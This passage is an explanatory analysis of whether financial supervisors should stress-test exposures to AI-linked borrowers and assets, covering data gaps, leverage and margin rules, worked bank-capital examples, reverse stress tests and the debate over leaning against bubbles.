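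These records are missing a lot. Only funds managed or domiciled in the UK have to report their derivatives, and the rules don't cover much of the lending by British banks' foreign units. AI shares trade mainly in New York, so the Bank probably sees only a small part of the borrowing against them. British regulators are working on a single reporting system in which firms would submit each piece of data once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a similar international plan.

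Off-balance-sheet deals are harder to trace. By November the Bank of England was describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and it has also warned that financial firms may not know their full exposure. To follow a deal like Hyperion through the financial system, a supervisor would need to know who the tenant is, when the lease can end, who guarantees the building's value and up to what amount, and who owns the bonds. Meta's lenders know most of this about Hyperion, but no public authority appears to collect it for every such deal.

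Existing reports could include some of the missing information. Since the end of 2024, large US banks have had to report their loans to non-banks by type of borrower, separating, for example, private equity funds from firms that lend to businesses. Adding an AI marker to each loan would remove much of the guesswork that the Chicago Fed researchers faced. Someone would still have to decide how to treat borrowers only partly tied to AI, such as a utility that sells a third of its power to data centres.

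### Limits on borrowing by funds

Better data alone would not stop hedge funds from borrowing too much. In July 2025 the FSB recommended that governments choose from two groups of measures. Measures in the first group, such as minimum margins on repo loans or derivatives, apply to a type of trade regardless of who makes it. Those in the second, such as a cap on total leverage, apply to the fund itself. The Bank of England supports the recommendations. In November 2026 the ECB called for limits on hedge funds' leverage and tougher margin safeguards.

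A minimum margin sets a ceiling on leverage:

highest possible leverage = 1 / minimum margin

Credit Suisse required Archegos to post margin of 7.5%, which lets a fund hold positions worth about 13 times its own money. A 20% minimum would limit it to five times.

Regulators have already used a stricter approach for the funds that caused the UK government bond crisis of 2022. The Bank of England recommended in 2023 that these funds hold enough spare money to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, and Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the funds have their legal home, later required 3 points. The rule is in effect a permanent stress test. Applied to shares, it would be quite demanding. If a broker asks for a margin of one third and a fund has to survive a 40% fall without a margin call, it can hold shares worth at most 1.67 times its own money:

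1 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 1/3) = 1.67

Any such rule would be hard to time. If regulators raised margins while funds were already at their limits, the funds would have to sell, which the rule is meant to prevent. Funds can also move trades to a country with looser rules, which limits what a single regulator can achieve.

The IMF has focused on banks that lend to investment funds and other non-banks, and in October 2025 it urged supervisors to include non-banks in their stress tests. It calculated that if non-banks drew all their bank credit lines and regulators treated loans to them as riskier, banks holding about 10% of US banking assets and 30% of European ones would see their capital ratios fall by more than 1 percentage point. A fall of that size would strain most banks but would not bring them close to failure. A group of experts advising the European Systemic Risk Board proposed regular model-based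 tests of the whole EU financial system, and these are due to become part of the Board's work.

### Proposals in the United States

Some Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, have urged the Financial Stability Oversight Council to investigate the borrowing that funds AI data centres. Other proposals in Congress deal with the use of AI. A 2023 bill by Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy, for example, would have required the Council to coordinate the response to threats such as faked videos and many firms relying on the same AI model.

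In 2025 the Federal Reserve ran an exploratory analysis alongside its usual stress test, with no effect on any bank's capital requirement. One part assumed heavy losses at non-banks during a global recession, and another assumed that five large hedge funds failed at once. The largest banks could withstand both. The same format would suit a scenario in which AI borrowers fail.

In 2024 the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, ordered large dealers to report the repo loans they negotiate privately. Hedge funds often borrow in this market without posting any margin. But US regulators postponed an expansion of the confidential reports that hedge funds file three times in 2025, after the industry complained about the cost.

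### Investors' own tests

Norway's wealth fund, which is worth about $2 trillion and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares, included an "AI correction" in its own 2025 stress test. In that scenario, the shares it holds lost about 53% of their value and the whole fund lost about 35%.

Such a loss would hurt Norway without forcing the fund to sell much. The fund has hardly any debt, and only the Norwegian government can withdraw from it. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year. After a 35% fall, the same sum would be about 4.6% of what was left, and the government would have to choose between cutting its budget and using up the fund faster.

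The fund might even be a large buyer, because it aims to keep about 70% of its money in shares. For every $100 it held before the crash, it would have $70 in shares and $30 in other assets. Afterwards it would have about $33 in shares and $32 in other assets, so it would have to buy $12.50 of shares to get back to 70%. For the whole fund, that is about $250 billion. It could spread the purchases over months, so they would not help anyone on the worst day, but few other investors could buy as much.

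Most investors keep their tests private, and the tests usually leave out how other investors will react. Each investor takes the fall in prices as given and calculates its own loss. A pension fund might plan to sell corporate bonds and buy cheap shares to restore its target mix, without knowing that a hundred other pension funds plan to do the same. Their combined sales would raise companies' borrowing costs when credit was already tight, and each fund would get less for its bonds than its test had assumed.

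## Should supervisors test AI-linked assets explicitly?

By December 2026 no supervisor had published a test of what banks, funds and insurers would lose together in a crash that began with AI. In July the Bank of England warned that financial firms may not know their full exposure to AI companies, which is a reason for an explicit test, but it also judged that earlier bank tests were severe enough to cover an AI crash.

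Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has said that AI-specific stress tests could be "extremely valuable", according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. But he was speaking to the parliamentary inquiry into the use of AI in finance, which is a separate risk from the valuations of AI-linked assets.

### Holdings under different labels

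Ordinary portfolios hold AI-linked assets under names that do not mention AI. Suppose a pension scheme divides £1 billion among four managers. The AI-linked amounts and loss rates below are invented.

| Label in the scheme's accounts | Holding, £ million | AI-linked part, £ million | Loss on that part | Loss, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global share fund | 500 | 125 | 50% | 62.5 |
| Corporate bonds | 250 | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
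| Private credit | 150 | 30 | 40% | 12.0 |
| Infrastructure | 100 | 25 | 40% | 10.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | | 88.5 |

The trustees probably bought the bonds, private credit and infrastructure partly to balance the shares, but these assets would lose £26 million in the same crash. A general scenario applies one loss rate to all infrastructure and another to all private credit, so the trustees could run it without finding out that a fifth of the scheme depends on AI. With an AI scenario, they would have to ask all four managers how much of their holdings depends on AI.

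Many firms would find it hard to add up their AI exposure. In 2013 the Basel Committee published principles for adding up risks across a bank, because in the 2008 crisis many banks could not quickly total what a single borrower owed them. Ten years later it found that only two of 31 globally important banks fully complied. AI exposure is harder to total than a named borrower's debts, because someone must first decide which borrowers count as AI-linked.

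Testing AI-linked assets could be useful even if the losses turned out to be small. Banque de France and Bank of England staff report that the first British system-wide exercise brought together parts of firms that normally work separately, which should leave them better prepared for other crises. Supervisors who learned that AI losses were small could also spend their time on something else.

### Several borrowers, one bet

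Suppose a bank lends to a chipmaker, a power company and a data-centre fund, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year. If the defaults are independent, the chance that all three default is 5% × 5% × 5%, or one in 8,000. Now suppose there is a 4% chance of a collapse in demand for AI, and each borrower would then have an 80% chance of defaulting. Each borrower's overall risk can still be 5%, but the chance that all three default rises to about one in 50. A bank that assesses its borrowers one at a time would miss this increase.

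The Chicago Fed researchers warned that software, chip and power companies could get into trouble together in this way. Past data are a poor guide to how likely this is, because the borrowers have changed. The share of large banks' software lending rated B or below rose from 14% in 2019 to 26% in 2025. In December 2025 the Bank of England urged investors and lenders to understand their exposures in scenarios where correlations and losses exceed historical norms. A model based only on past data cannot produce such scenarios, so someone has to design them.

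The growth of the debt is a reason to test soon. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need still more finance in 2027 and to raise it in more markets, according to Morningstar. But because the debt is growing fast, the results of a slow test may be out of date by the time they are ready.

### Equal severity, different results

The main argument against an explicit test is that general scenarios are already harsher than an AI crash is likely to be. American banks think these scenarios are too harsh. In FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, six trade associations say the Federal Reserve should test only risks that banks may plausibly face.

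But two equally severe scenarios can distribute losses differently across borrowers. Suppose two banks each hold $100 billion of loans, and two scenarios cause the average bank the same loss. In the general scenario, AI borrowers default as often as other businesses. In the AI scenario, they default much more often, and other businesses default slightly less often.

| Type of loan | Average bank, $ billion | Specialist bank, $ billion | Loss rate, general scenario | Loss rate, AI scenario |
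|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-linked businesses | 2 | 7 | 9% | 50% |
| Other businesses | 38 | 33 | 9% | 7% |
| Households | 60 | 60 | 3% | 2.9% |

Each bank starts with $8.4 billion of CET1 capital, which is 12% of its $70 billion of risk-weighted assets, and earns $3 billion before losses.

| Result | Average bank | Specialist bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, general scenario | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
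| CET1 ratio afterwards | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Loss, AI scenario | $5.4 billion | $7.6 billion |
| CET1 ratio afterwards | 8.6% | 5.5% |

The general scenario makes the two banks look identical, because it treats a data-centre loan like a loan to a supermarket. In the AI scenario, the specialist bank's ratio falls by 6.5 percentage points instead of 3.4. A third bank with no AI loans would do better in the AI scenario than in the general one, ending with a ratio of 9.8%. If supervisors ran both scenarios and set each bank's capital by its worse result, only the specialist would need more capital.

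The example depends on a loss rate that nobody has observed. If the AI loans lost 25% instead of 50%, the specialist would end with 8.0%, and a separate test would hardly have been worth running.

### The other objections

**An explicit AI test may prepare firms for the wrong shock.** A bank that prepared only for an AI disappointment might feel safer after moving money from data centres into software loans, but those loans can lose value if AI succeeds. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group at the London School of Economics, says that a single scenario cannot cover all the relevant risks. Supervisors could test for an AI crash alongside a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that it ruins software borrowers, and keep the general recession scenario as well.

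Stress tests can misjudge losses even when the scenario is well chosen. The market shock in the Federal Reserve's 2020 test happened to resemble the real one that March. Two advocates for the banking industry argue in *The Fed's stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change* that comparing the test with what happened shows how poor the Federal Reserve's loss forecasts are. The comparison is not quite fair, since the Federal Reserve rescued the bond market within weeks and the test assumed no rescue. But models that forecast ordinary trading losses poorly will do no better with data-centre loans, which have almost no history of default.

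**Testing only banks would miss much AI funding.** *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) reports BIS findings that much of this funding passes through private credit, which regulators supervise only loosely. The Chicago Fed researchers cite a JP Morgan estimate that AI companies had issued about $1.2 trillion of debt, eight times what they and related industries had drawn from large banks. This is a good argument for extending the tests beyond banks, although supervisors cannot compel foreign funds to take part.

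**Publication may move markets or imply that prices are wrong.** In July 2026 the Bank of England published a scenario in which American shares fall by 45%, and the Nasdaq reached a record three months later. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, has said of AI shares that "everybody's priced to be a winner", according to Claims Journal, so investors already know that the Bank has doubts. Few people treat the Federal Reserve's scenario of a 58% fall in shares as a forecast. Publishing losses for named firms would be riskier, but system-wide exercises publish only combined results.

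False reassurance may be a bigger danger than alarm. In July 2010 European supervisors published a test that both of Ireland's largest banks passed, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The American test of 2009 found that ten of 19 banks together needed about $75 billion more capital, but it calmed investors, partly because the government had promised to provide any capital the banks could not raise. An AI test with a mild scenario that everyone passed could do more harm than no test.

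Data on private deals are thin, but firms can often set an upper limit on their exposure without knowing the details. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to private credit funds whose contracts let them put at most 20% of their portfolios into data centres. Even if the bank does not know what the funds own, it knows that at most about $2 billion of its lending depends on data centres. If it could survive losing all $2 billion, it needs no better data. If the contracts contain no limit, the bank learns that it cannot cap its exposure this way, which is useful to know. Thin data are a stronger objection to precise results, because a capital ratio given to one decimal place would suggest a knowledge of leases and guarantees that nobody has.

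### Which kind of test?

| Option | Cost | Coverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI variant of the annual bank test | Moderate, but banks would contest it because it affects their capital | Large banks | About a year |
| Exploratory bank test without capital consequences | Moderate | Large banks, including their loans to funds | Under a year |
| System-wide exercise | High | Banks, funds and insurers, and how they react to each other | About a year and a half |
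| Reverse stress test | Low to moderate | Any firm with a clear point of failure | A few months |
| Monitoring alone | Low | Whatever firms already report | Continuous |

The speeds in the table are rough estimates based on past exercises.

An AI variant of the annual test would have the most force, because in the US the result helps set how much capital a bank must hold. It would also be slow for the same reason. SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency* argues that the scenarios ultimately determine the cost of loans, so SIFMA's members have a strong reason to dispute each number in the yearly comment period. The Federal Reserve also said that its reforms would reduce the volatility of capital requirements, and an AI shock that appeared one year and disappeared the next would increase it.

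Most of the dispute goes away if the test does not affect banks' capital requirements, as with the Federal Reserve's exploratory analysis in 2025. A similar analysis of AI-linked assets would identify specialist banks like the one in the example, but it would not show what happened when funds and insurers sold assets or stopped lending.

Only a system-wide exercise can show that, but it takes the most effort because many firms have to produce new data and work out their own responses. Banque de France and Bank of England staff mention a less demanding version, in which the authorities do the analysis themselves and ask firms to comment on it. This looks like a sensible compromise for AI debt. It would give less detail about how each firm would behave, but the authorities could finish it before the debt doubled again.

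Monitoring costs the least and runs all year, but it only measures what firms hold. Two funds with the same shares in chipmakers look equally risky in the data, even if one would have to sell after a 10% fall and the other could wait for years.

### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and works backward to what would cause it. The specialist bank in the example reaches the 4.5% minimum when its capital falls to $3.15 billion. Since it starts with $8.4 billion and earns $3 billion, it can lose $8.25 billion. Its other loans lose about $4.05 billion in the AI scenario, which leaves $4.2 billion to absorb losses on its AI loans, so it would reach the minimum if those loans lost 60% of their value. The average bank could lose all of its AI loans and stay above the minimum.

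To use this result, supervisors only have to judge whether a 60% loss on the AI loans is plausible. They don't have to agree on how likely an AI crash is or publish a view on share prices. They can also look for combinations of losses. The specialist bank would still fall to the minimum if it lost only 30% on the AI loans but another $2.1 billion on loans to private credit funds, which might well happen in the same crash.

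British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since 2010. In December 2025 the ECB announced one for 2026, in which 110 banks had to work out what geopolitical events would lower their CET1 ratios by at least 3 percentage points. A test of AI-linked assets could use the same method. For its first system-wide exercise, the Bank of England similarly chose a shock that would force most participants to raise cash or capital but would not move any single price further than it had moved in some past ten-day period.

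Reverse tests have weaknesses. A bank can fail in many ways, and its managers may choose a scenario so unlikely that it doesn't reflect badly on them. Each firm also finds its own breaking point, so the results are hard to add up. Many investors, such as pension schemes and unleveraged funds, have no obvious point of failure, so it is more useful to ask how large a loss would make them sell.

### Acting without a test

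Supervisors could act directly instead of testing, for example by setting minimum margins, which would limit the forced selling of shares. The US Federal Reserve sets the minimum percentage of the price that investors must put down when they buy shares with a broker's loan. It changed this minimum more than 20 times between 1934 and 1974, within a range of 40% to 100%, and has kept it at 50% since. Most later studies found that the changes had little effect on share prices or volatility. Large hedge funds can also avoid the 50% rule with swaps, or with accounts in which brokers set margin by the risk of the whole portfolio. A new rule would have to cover these too, or funds would change how they borrowed.

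A limit on each fund's total leverage is harder to avoid because it counts loans and swaps together, but it needs agreement between countries. Either rule would limit forced selling of shares but would do little about a data-centre loan that a pension fund bought with its own money.

Disclosure rules would deal with that loan more directly. They could require companies to publish the length of each data-centre lease and the cap and end date of any guarantee. This would cost little and would help investors even if AI prospers. But it would not stop lenders from lending too much, and during a boom they often accept risks they can see.

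Higher bank buffers would absorb losses from any cause, but a general buffer does not vary with a bank's AI lending. An extra 1% of risk-weighted assets would require each bank in the example to hold another $700 million of capital, although one has three and a half times as much in AI loans as the other. Regulators could instead raise the risk weight on AI loans from 100% to 150%. To keep their capital ratios at 12%, the specialist would then need another $420 million of capital and the average bank another $120 million. But banks would also have a reason to leave AI lending to private credit funds, which are not subject to the rule and report less to supervisors.

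In November 2026 the Bank of England planned to lower capital requirements for some domestic banks while making resilience to a turn in sentiment about AI a supervisory priority, according to CFi.CN. These aims are compatible if the risk lies with a few banks or outside banking, but the Bank would need something like an AI test to know that. It could also release the 2% countercyclical buffer in a crisis, which would free $1.4 billion of capital for a bank with $70 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in the UK.

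Some of these measures do not depend on a test. Margin rules that cover swaps, and fuller disclosure of guarantees, would help even in crashes unrelated to AI, so there is little reason to delay them two years for an AI test. A special risk weight for AI loans, by contrast, would require regulators to show that the loans are riskier than others, and a test would be one of the few ways to do it.

### Leaning against bubbles or cleaning up afterwards

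This debate stems from an older one about whether central banks should raise interest rates to restrain a bubble, which economists call leaning, or wait for it to burst and then cut rates, which they call cleaning up.

Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, favoured cleaning up after bubbles. He argued that they are very hard to identify until they burst, and that a rate rise large enough to stop one would also damage the rest of the economy. In 1999 the economists Ben Bernanke and Mark Gertler reached a similar conclusion from a model in which central banks did best by responding to share prices only when those prices changed the outlook for inflation. The recession of 2001 was mild, which seemed to support this view.

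Economists at the BIS, including Claudio Borio and William White, thought that low inflation could hide a dangerous build-up of debt. The 2008 crisis made their case much stronger. Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor later studied 17 countries since 1870 and found that recessions were deeper after credit-financed bubbles. On that evidence, the AI boom became more dangerous when spending outgrew the hyperscalers' profits and companies borrowed to fund it.

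Interest rates are still a weak tool against investor enthusiasm. Raising them by one point for two years lowers the present value of later profits by only about 2%, and the main chip index rose by 97% in the first half of 2026. Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, calculated that a one-point rise lasting a year would raise unemployment by about half a point, and that the costs of raising rates to protect financial stability exceed the benefits. Japan's central bank made a much larger rise, from 2.5% to 6%, in 1989 and 1990. Share prices roughly halved within a year and the economy was weak for a decade, although the huge debts from the boom caused much of that damage.

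Jeremy Stein, then a Federal Reserve governor, pointed out in 2013 that raising interest rates to restrain a boom has one advantage over regulation, which is that rates affect every borrower, including those that no supervisor watches. This advantage matters more for AI debt than it did for mortgages at regulated banks.

In late 2026 central banks were only partly free to choose between restraining share prices and cutting rates after a crash. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve officials discussed the risks from an AI bubble, and that some suggested a half-point rate rise for December. Inflation was reason enough for the rise, so this is weak evidence that they meant to restrain share prices. But AI borrowers would pay the higher rate whatever the motive, and a central bank that is fighting inflation may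 not be able to cut rates quickly after a crash, as the Federal Reserve did in 2001.

Since 2008 many central banks have aimed interest rates mainly at inflation and left bubbles to macroprudential rules. The Federal Reserve's stress test already leans against bubbles a little, because its formula assumes a larger crash after share prices have risen. An explicit AI test could lean further if it raised capital requirements for the most exposed banks. Even if it didn't affect capital requirements, it would be useful to an authority that intends only to clean up after a crash, which would need to know in advance which lenders are likely to need help.
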